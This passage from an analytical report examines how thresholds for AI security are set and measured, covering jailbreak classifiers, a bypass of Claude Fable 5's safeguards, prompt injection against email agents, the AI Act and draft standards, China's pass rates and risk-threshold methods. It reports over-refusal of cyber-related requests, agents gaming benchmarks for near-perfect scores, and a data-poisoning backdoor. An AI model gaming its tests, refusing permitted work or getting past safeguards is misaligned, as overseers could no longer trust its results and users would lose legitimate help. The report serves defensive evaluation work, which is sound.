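In practice, flags are rarely independent, because traffic changes with the time of day and one frustrated user may retry a blocked request 20 times. If the true standard deviation is 14 rather than 7, a limit of 71 would cause one or two false alarms every day. Schroeder and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable range on the average and standard deviation of past data, which avoids the Poisson assumption. The operator could calculate separate ranges for weekday mornings and Sunday nights.

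### Detectors in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of Anthropic's classifier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The increase in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations, so the true increase could have been from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs, including their own version of the first generation. Outside testers, whom Anthropic paid for successful attacks, tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

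| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

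The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. If the earlier classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model, classifiers that cost 3.5% as much would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the earlier and later classifiers guarded different models.

Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The two middle designs refused less than the final one.

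The evidence on security is even weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and never got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design may well be the most secure, but a single vulnerability is too little data to establish that.

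The refusal rate for the final design comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real traffic without blocking anything. This is a good way to set an alarm level, because detectors behave differently on different traffic. Anthropic set the designs in the first two rows to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

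For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic set the safeguards to be much more sensitive. It said at launch that they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they do, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than an outright refusal would. Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and can change how many it blocks.

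An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates for some users. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." If 2% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted all of them, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the average. An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for the groups most likely to encounter them.

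Some attacks can also be detected only across several requests. VKTR reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, to help find such attacks and reduce false alarms. Business customers have to accept that the company stores their data for longer.

### Repairing a detector

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could do the same.

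Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the reported method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new method. The change also made the safeguards flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic made the opposite adjustment for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Switching off most of the classifier would also have reduced them, so the figure shows an improvement only if the classifier still detects harmful requests well. Anthropic says that the new classifier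 still generally triggers on harmful and professional research content, but gives no detection rate.

Each repair could count as one incident or one update in an operator's records, though the two differ greatly in importance. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 however easy it is to use, so its score can fall as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today.

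### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of monitoring and updating AI systems continuously, instead of securing them once. NIST concludes from it that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. The proof is by one of its scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

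- The system accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
- A policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many forbidden ones, because adding harmless text to one gives a longer one.
- A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof.

The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify, whatever proof it receives. The statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt, which means that the Kolmogorov complexity of x is greater than n.

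Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a search program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted, then print that prompt. For large n, the search program would be shorter than n bits, which is the same contradiction as in the proof that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable.

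The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt can't verify the statement, but no prompt evades it. The proof also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, because its search goes through them one by one.

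Vassilev argues informally that any filter loose enough to be useful must let some attacks through, because a finite set of rules can't cover all the ambiguities of human language. This is plausible and fits the record of defences that skilled attackers have beaten, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

A second version of the theorem covers real systems, whose limited context window makes the number of possible prompts finite. In principle, a filter could then check each prompt against a complete list of the forbidden ones. In practice nobody could make the list, because the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier has about 2^557,000 possible full-length inputs. Vassilev also points out that there are too many prompts to test, and this is a better reason to expect gaps than the theorem is.

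The proof changes little for a one-time pass mark. It gives no attack, success rate or cost, so it can't show whether a limit of 1% is too high or too low. It is also consistent with a claim such as "these attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time in June." A certificate promising security against every future prompt would be unjustified, but Herley's argument had already shown that testing can't support such a promise.

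The better evidence for continuous testing is that good results have quickly gone out of date. New attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%, and Rehberger broke Claude Code's auto mode less than two weeks after it became the default. Given these results, Vassilev's advice makes sense whether or not the law requires operators to monitor a product after release. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the system to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend.

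Operators also need to measure the detector again after each update. A new classifier that flags more harmless requests, as Fable 5's did, could raise the normal count from 50 an hour to 70. An operator who kept the old limit of 71 would then get an alarm almost every other hour, even with no attack under way.

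## Numbers in standards and law

Developers and operators can change a limit as soon as a new test gives them reason to. A legal minimum takes years to write and revise, and most AI security rules contain no numerical limits. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law determine which companies have extra duties, but don't specify how well their models must withstand attack.

### Articles 15 and 72 of the AI Act

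Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no threshold for any of these, whether in success rate, distance or cost. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.

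Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested the system, but each provider can choose its own test. The company's email agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but a version that sorted job applications would be, because employment is one of the areas the Act lists. One provider of such an agent might report that 1% of 500 old attacks succeeded, while a rival might report a 6% success rate after a week of attacks designed for its product. The second agent could easily be more secure, and nothing in Article 15 would help a buyer find out.

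Article 72 requires providers to have a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform after release, so that they can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. This monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article doesn't name any metric, alarm level or testing interval, so the provider of the hiring agent would have to decide whether to plant hostile applications every week or once a year.

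As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm adds that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it formally kept its original date of August 2, 2026, but it can have little effect before the later dates because its purpose is to check compliance with Chapter III requirements.

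Providers can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law that covers most hardware and software. A high-risk AI system within that act's scope counts as compliant if it meets the conditions in the act's Article 12. The European Union added a matching paragraph to the AI Act in the 2026 amendments. One of the Article 12 conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, but that level is undefined.

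The Cyber Resilience Act comes close to setting a numeric limit. If the manufacturer's risk assessment makes the requirement applicable, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. This limit of zero makes sense for ordinary software, because a manufacturer can repair a known flaw before release, but it is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, attackers hijacked every model at least once. A strict reading of the requirement could therefore keep all such agents off the market, while a loose reading would exempt the main way of attacking them.

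### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standard meant to give Article 15 its technical content. Their May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), sets out a procedure in which the provider describes the system and its surroundings, identifies weaknesses and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, tests the system, and documents the results.

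The draft includes four principles for interpreting it. The third is that a provider may use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable for its type of system, as long as it can justify them in its technical documentation. The fourth is that following the standard doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand every attack, because nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

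Any pass mark would belong in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". That clause shares a page with two types of testing and the start of the documentation requirements, so it has no room for a table of limits for each attack and type of system. The draft also has no annex on test limits and incorporates no other standard that could supply them. A single general figure would fit, but it would have to suit both image classifiers and hiring agents, so the clause more likely leaves the provider to set the criteria.

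The draft's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Criteria can be objective without being numeric. For example, an assessor can check whether the testers knew how the defence worked, or whether the provider repeated its tests after changing the model. The draft has separate clauses on what testers should assume an attacker knows, which events require new tests, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If those clauses are demanding, they could improve security more than a pass mark on an easy test would.

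The draft gives much less space to language models than to older kinds of AI. Its measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples take up about two pages each, while those against threats specific to generative AI take up about one. It does define indirect prompt injection, the kind that threatens the email agent. The definition is useful because Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, and its phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" comes from research on images.

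National standards bodies invited comments on CEN's draft in the summer of 2026. In Lithuania, the enquiry ran from May 15 to July 14. A formal vote normally follows, but *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for the AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, the organisations can skip the vote and leave any comments for the next version. A country that had asked for a pass mark might have to wait for that version. Even a published standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

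### ETSI and NIST

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, already has a general standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It is based on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Developers have to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, and operators have to test before deployment. The standard recommends independent testers. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, called it a "common, rigorous foundation for securing AI systems", according to Security World Market. The standard requires developers to take certain steps but sets no maximum failure rate, so a developer whose agent failed 5% of its tests could still comply.

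NIST's main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates and documents its system's security, but it chooses its own metrics and decides how much risk to tolerate. In December 2025 NIST added a preliminary draft on cybersecurity and AI, which ranks desirable outcomes by priority but sets no thresholds for meeting them.

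One reason for this approach is that these documents cover products ranging from spam filters to agents that move money, and a committee would have to agree on a separate limit for each.

### China's pass rates

The Chinese authorities did set numbers. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) comes from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It tells companies how to assess a chatbot or image generator before registering it with the government. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on November 1, 2025. The two documents contain the same pass rates:

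| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Limit | Status in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Requirement |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
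| Generated content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Requirement |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Reference method |

All six were requirements in 2024. The 2025 standard keeps two of them in its main text and moves the other four to an appendix marked "for reference".

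Under China's standards for generative AI, content is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, promoting terrorism, disclosing trade secrets and invading privacy, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, concludes that the standards reflect leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

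The limits on refusals are paired, like those on successful attacks and completed tasks in the email agent's release gate. A service that refused everything would meet the 95% minimum but exceed the 5% maximum. The questions it should answer must cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious company might otherwise block too much.

The software check of training data has a stricter limit than the human check, but the two limits may be equivalent because software probably misses more bad data. If 4% of the data is bad, people who catch all of it will find 96% of the data acceptable, while software that catches half of it will report 98%.

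A 90% pass rate on 1,000 questions gives a fairly clear result. If the questions are a fair sample, a service that fails on 11% of them has about a one-in-six chance of passing, and one that fails on 13% almost never passes. But the rate is an average over all 31 risks, so a service can pass while failing completely on some of them. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, of which only 50 need to be about promoting terrorism. A service that answered all 50 badly would lose about 2.5 percentage points. It could fail two more risks the same way and still pass if its other answers were acceptable.

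Each company also writes its own questions, which TC260 says it should update at least once a month. TC260 specifies how many questions there must be and which risks they must cover, but not how difficult they must be, so two companies can both score 92% on tests of very different difficulty. Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself as long as three responsible people signed the report. It could also depart from a requirement if it explained why and proved its own method equally effective, much as prEN 18282 would allow in Europe.

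The legal force of these numbers is hard to judge from the text alone. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the 2025 standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard supports the government's registration of AI services, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting approval. According to CSET, it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards while rushing to release new models.

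#### Safety or security?

The titles of both documents contain the Chinese word *ānquán*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The drafters used "security" in their English titles. CSET's translators mostly use "safety", because the documents are more about accidents and unforeseen problems than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

The numbers fit the translators' reading. The main text of the 2025 standard requires companies to monitor inputs continuously for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and to inspect models regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours an attacker can trigger). It sets no detection or success rate for any of these. The refusal test comes closest to measuring resistance to attack, but its questions don't have to include jailbreaks, so a model that refuses 95% of plain requests could still comply with most disguised ones.

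The 5% limit on bad training data isn't a security limit either. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor wasn't dangerous, since it only made the models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. A dataset could pass the 5% limit with tens of thousands of times as much poisoned text, and a random check of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss all 250 documents.

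The 2024 document set a threshold resembling an operator's alarm level. If a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day, the company had to take measures such as suspending the service. The 2025 standard replaces these figures with "many times" and "a certain number of times", and companies have to set their own rules and announce them. With the fixed limits, an attacker would know to stop after four tries a day. The limits also did not account for how often a company's filter raises false alarms, and a novelist writing about terrorism could easily set off five in a day.

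### Biometric login

Numeric limits have worked for one kind of AI that faces deliberate attack, the software that recognises a face or fingerprint to unlock a phone or log in to an account. NIST's 2025 authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, meaning that at most one stranger in 10,000 would match someone else's face or fingerprint by chance. The 2017 edition allowed 1 in 1,000.

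Separate limits cover fakes, such as a printed photograph, a silicone fingerprint or a mask, and these limits differ between organisations. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes login without passwords, began certifying biometric components in 2018. Its original rules allowed a component a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and let it accept a fake in at most 20% of attempts. NIST's 2017 edition recommended a limit of 10% for each type of fake. Google's rules for Android phones set a limit of 7% for simple fakes in the strongest class of biometric lock.

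All the limits on fakes are hundreds of times looser than the limit on chance matches. Strangers who match by chance aren't trying to deceive the system, so a laboratory can estimate how often they match by comparing ordinary people. Comparing 245 volunteers with each other gives 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the match rate of about 1 in 10,000, treating the pairs as independent. An attacker's success rate with a silicone finger, however, depends on how good the fake is.

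Several features of the problem make even these looser limits workable:

- **The task is narrow.** The software answers one question, whether this is the same person, and a laboratory always knows the right answer. A language model has no single task, and judges often disagree about whether its answer was harmful.
- **Testers can define the set of fakes.** FIDO groups them by how much time, skill and equipment they take to make, as smartcard assessors do with attacks. The limit applies to each type of fake separately, so a system can't make up for a weakness against masks by doing well against photographs.
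- **Accredited laboratories do the testing.** They follow a common procedure, and the manufacturer can't choose an easier one.

NIST also allows a biometric check only in combination with a physical device, such as the user's phone, and limits the number of failed attempts. Under the 2017 edition, a system with good detection of fakes could allow ten failures in a row. If a fake works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. That rate is less serious here than it would be for a password on a public website, where it would be terrible, because the attacker must first steal the phone and copy the owner's finger, then start again for the next victim.

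An email agent has none of these advantages. Anyone can send it a message, the attacker may get thousands of tries, and a template that hijacks one agent often works on others. A regulator could create some of these advantages, for example by requiring the agent to get approval on the user's phone before it sends money. A 5% limit on hijackings would be much easier to accept if a hijacked agent could only propose a payment.

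### Shared tests for language models

Several groups are trying to develop a common test procedure for language models, like the one that already exists for biometrics. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for tests of computing speed, has developed a benchmark for jailbreaks. According to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers first measure how safely a model responds to a standard set of hazardous requests, then disguise the requests with common jailbreak techniques, such as role-playing and encoding, and measure again. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap".

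Version 0.5 of the benchmark tested 39 text models. Their average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower grade. Five models that accept both images and text lost 25.27 points on average. The effect of each attack technique varied widely across models, so a test with only one or two techniques could have ranked them differently.

The gap between a model's safety score in ordinary use and its score under attack makes a poor pass mark because it depends on where the model starts. Suppose that under attack one model falls from 95% safe responses to 80%, and another falls from 50% to 45%. The second model looks more resilient because its gap is only 5 points, but under attack it gives harmful answers more than twice as often as the first. A developer could also shrink the gap by making a model less safe in ordinary use. A regulator who wanted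 a minimum standard should use the score under attack. The gap is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the problem is the model's basic training or its resistance to disguised requests.

MLCommons uses the same automated judge for both measurements, which removes part of the judge's error. If the judge correctly flags a fraction h of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, the measured gap is (h − f) times the true gap. With h at 90% and f at 10%, a true gap of 25 points would appear as 20. Every model's gap would shrink in the same proportion, so the models' order would stay the same. This no longer holds if the judge makes more mistakes on disguised requests than on plain ones, or on some models' answers than on others'.

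MLCommons warns that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Version 0.5 also covers only English and single-message attacks, and its results don't name the models. MLCommons planned a full release for early 2026. In February it presented version 0.7, a "taxonomy-first methodology" that starts by classifying the attacks (MLCommons, 2026). This version is still limited to single-message attacks. A good classification would let a tester say which types of attack a model withstood, which is closer to the biometric practice of testing each type of fake separately.

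MLCommons designed the benchmark to support ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires companies to assess their risks but doesn't set a score they must reach. Companies could all measure their models with the same benchmark, with each setting its own target for resilience. A company could then add a filter and measure its model again.

A 2026 report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, takes a similar approach to safeguards against biological misuse. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, how often their safeguards block harmless requests, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs after a bypass. A jailbroken model that gives vague answers is less dangerous than one that gives accurate instructions, even if the same attack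 succeeds on both.

GovAI also wants separate results for each major way a company offers a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and looser ones for approved researchers or on another company's platform, so a single figure could be wrong for most of its users. Within a capability tier, safeguards should become stronger as the model offers more help with biology. For vetted scientists, the report recommends fewer restrictions on the model and more oversight of its use.

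The report sketches how a regulator or developer might combine such results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker. Like the smartcard bands, these levels would describe the attacker a product can withstand. They would suit a regulator better than a raw success rate, because a rule could require protection against a skilled individual for one model and against a well-funded group for another. As with any composite score, a strong component could offset a weak one, such as when strong filters make up for a weak check on who gets access. Basing the level on the weakest safeguard would avoid this.

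Benchmarks for this approach are starting to appear. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones. The Chinese refusal tests use the same pairing. Both provide limited evidence, because they use plain questions that a determined attacker will rephrase.

### The case against a security meter

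The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that no benchmark score can show a company whether its AI is secure. It says that benchmarks measure narrow performance and that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, because models can learn from the questions. The institute cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that an agent could exploit eight prominent agent benchmarks to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

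The institute also compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when people focused on one type of bug and on hiring testers to break in. Over the following decades, companies moved on to examining code and designs, and then to comparing their security practices. BSIMM, the institute's main example, records which security activities companies do so that others can compare their own. The institute expects AI to follow a similar course. Until then, it recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up training data.

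Schneier's *On AI Security* (2026) quotes the summary and calls the report "good". Fortune (2026) likewise reports that there is no settled view of what it means to measure an AI system's security, and cites Gary McGraw, one of the institute's founders, on the gaps in current benchmarks. McGraw also helped create BSIMM, so the institute's preference for that kind of standard is unsurprising, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

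The Berkeley result is a good reason not to write a published benchmark into law, because a company with a product to sell has a stronger incentive than a researcher to look for shortcuts. But those benchmarks measured whether agents could complete tasks, and the shortcuts worked because the scoring programs were carelessly written. The result has little bearing on a test in which skilled people spend a week trying to steal a file from an agent and a program checks whether the file got out. A successful theft in such a test would not be an artefact of the scoring.

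Process rules also pose a measurement problem, because a company can follow them without becoming more secure. BSIMM, for example, shows that a company reviews its designs and trains its staff, but not whether attackers find it harder to break in as a result. If nobody measures the outcome, Herley's objection that lists of security requirements only grow applies fully. A large company can afford the extra paperwork more easily than a small one, whether or not it improves security.

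A company can follow a process conscientiously and still have a weak product. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which beat most of them. The designers of those defences would probably have satisfied a rule requiring them to test against relevant attacks and document the results. A rule requiring tests by adaptive attackers would have exposed the weakness without setting a pass mark.

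Numbers can therefore be useful in a process rule if they specify the effort required rather than the result. The Chinese documents already specify sample sizes and monthly updates. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning after they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. For an AI agent, a standard could require 40 hours of attacks by two outside experts who know the design, at least 300 scenarios, and a new test after every change of model. These numbers are easier to defend than a maximum attack success rate because testers can partly calculate their effect. For example, if there are no failures in 300 independent scenarios, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1% for attacks of that kind. The requirements also remain useful when someone invents a better attack, because the experts can use it in the next test.

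The effort put into a security test can be as hard to check as security itself. If a rule required two experts to attack an agent for 40 hours, a company could hire lenient experts who spend the time on attacks they expect to fail. Accredited laboratories would help, as they do in biometrics, and so would checking that the same experts can break an agent with known weaknesses. Regulators could also require companies to publish the test results, so that buyers could compare agents before anyone agreed on a pass mark.

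A pass mark is easiest to justify for well-known attacks. A regulator could keep a list of public prompt injection templates and require that none of them makes an email agent send a file to a stranger. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards does something similar for jailbreaks. Passing would show only that the provider had dealt with old attacks, but the test would be clear and easy to run, and a provider that failed it would struggle to argue that its level of cybersecurity was "appropriate".

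## How to choose a threshold

A rule that an agent must withstand a list of old attacks needs little justification. A limit on attacks in general needs more, and the usual way to justify one is to start from the harm and work back to the metric. Suppose the company sells its email agent to other firms, which together receive 100,000 hostile emails a year. It could set a limit on the success rate in five steps:

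1. Choose a unit of harm. The company counts dollars stolen per year through changed payment details.
2. Decide how much harm is tolerable. It settles on $5,000 a year.
3. Model how the metric affects the harm. If each theft costs $5,000, the yearly loss is 100,000 × the success rate × $5,000.
4. Solve for the limit. The loss averages $5,000 when the success rate is 1 in 100,000, which means one theft a year.
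5. Add a margin for error. If the firms could easily receive three times as many hostile emails as expected, the limit should be 1 in 300,000.

Even without the margin, the 3/n rule requires about 300,000 hostile emails with no successful attacks to support this limit at 95% confidence. A test of that size is possible, since the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described attracted nearly as many attempts. But attacks on the most resistant model in that competition succeeded 0.5% of the time, which is 500 times the limit.

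For a clean result to support the limit, next year's attacks must also resemble those in the tests. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked at least 60% of the time. If someone found an attack on the email agent that worked as often, ten emails would cause about six thefts, more than the company was willing to accept in five years.

"At most one theft a year" can also mean either an average of one a year or a high probability of no more than one in any given year. If thefts average one a year, there is a 26% chance of two or more in a given year. A company that wants to be 95% sure of having no more than one needs an average of about 0.36. That lowers the limit to about 1 in 280,000 and raises the number of clean trials to about 845,000.

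Changing another part of the formula is often easier. If the agent can't alter payments above $500, each theft costs at most a tenth as much, so the company can accept a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and needs only 30,000 clean trials. Asking a person to approve each change might help much less. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a check that weak would raise the acceptable success rate only to about 1 in 86,000.

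### One in a billion

Aviation has a much stricter limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

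In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing alone cannot establish such figures for software. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. An engineer can be confident in a failure rate of one in a billion after a feasible test only if they already had strong reasons to believe in it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that knowledge of the design or the development process could provide such reasons.

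The same formula applies to the email agent, with emails in place of hours. After 300,000 failed attacks, the chance that the next 100,000 will all fail is 75%.

Engineers can reach very low failure rates for hardware by using redundant parts. If three independent pumps each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works less well for software, because different programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. It works even less well against attackers, who look for an email that gets past both the filter and the model, so multiplying the failure rates of the two would understate the risk.

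### How much harm is tolerable

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have three main ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable. They copy the limits of other industries, weigh costs against benefits, or look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most seem to copy other industries' limits. Many, for instance, cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year.

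The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, British law requires operators to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Copying existing thresholds gives much less consistent answers for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator could therefore find precedents for very different thresholds.

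The differences arise partly because some regulators object more strongly to one large accident than to many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill ten people, 1 in 10 million for 100 people and 1 in a billion for 1,000. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare. By contrast, the email company's formula gives one theft of $5 million the same weight as 1,000 thefts of $5,000. But a small customer could survive a $5,000 theft and go bankrupt after a $5 million one.

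The right limit also depends on what it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit for each email agent does not limit the total number of thefts. If 1,000 companies sell agents that each allow one theft a year, there will be 1,000 thefts a year. A regulator who would accept only 100 a year has to make the limit for each agent ten times as strict, and tighten it again if more companies enter the market.

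Weighing costs against benefits is the most systematic method, but it requires a measure of the benefits. Maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to estimate the benefit. Koessler and colleagues think this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

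A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company has to add safeguards. Capability matters for security because it affects how much damage someone can do with a jailbroken model.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself. A company can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that the estimated risk was acceptable. The company can still choose any safeguards that keep the risk below the limit.

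A capability threshold can be too strict if it ignores how likely the harm is. A model might be able to help with an attack that few people want to carry out, or that existing defences would stop. But capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from, and because the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers.

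Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without more safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold used in everyday decisions. Until risk estimates improve, they should be only one of several considerations. For example, crossing a risk threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, without automatically blocking a release.

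This doesn't make the risk estimate more accurate. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the capability threshold may be far off too. But people can argue about the estimate before a particular product's release depends on it, and outsiders can check the reasoning.

### A harm model for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn this approach into minimum thresholds that all AI companies could share. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate

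expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

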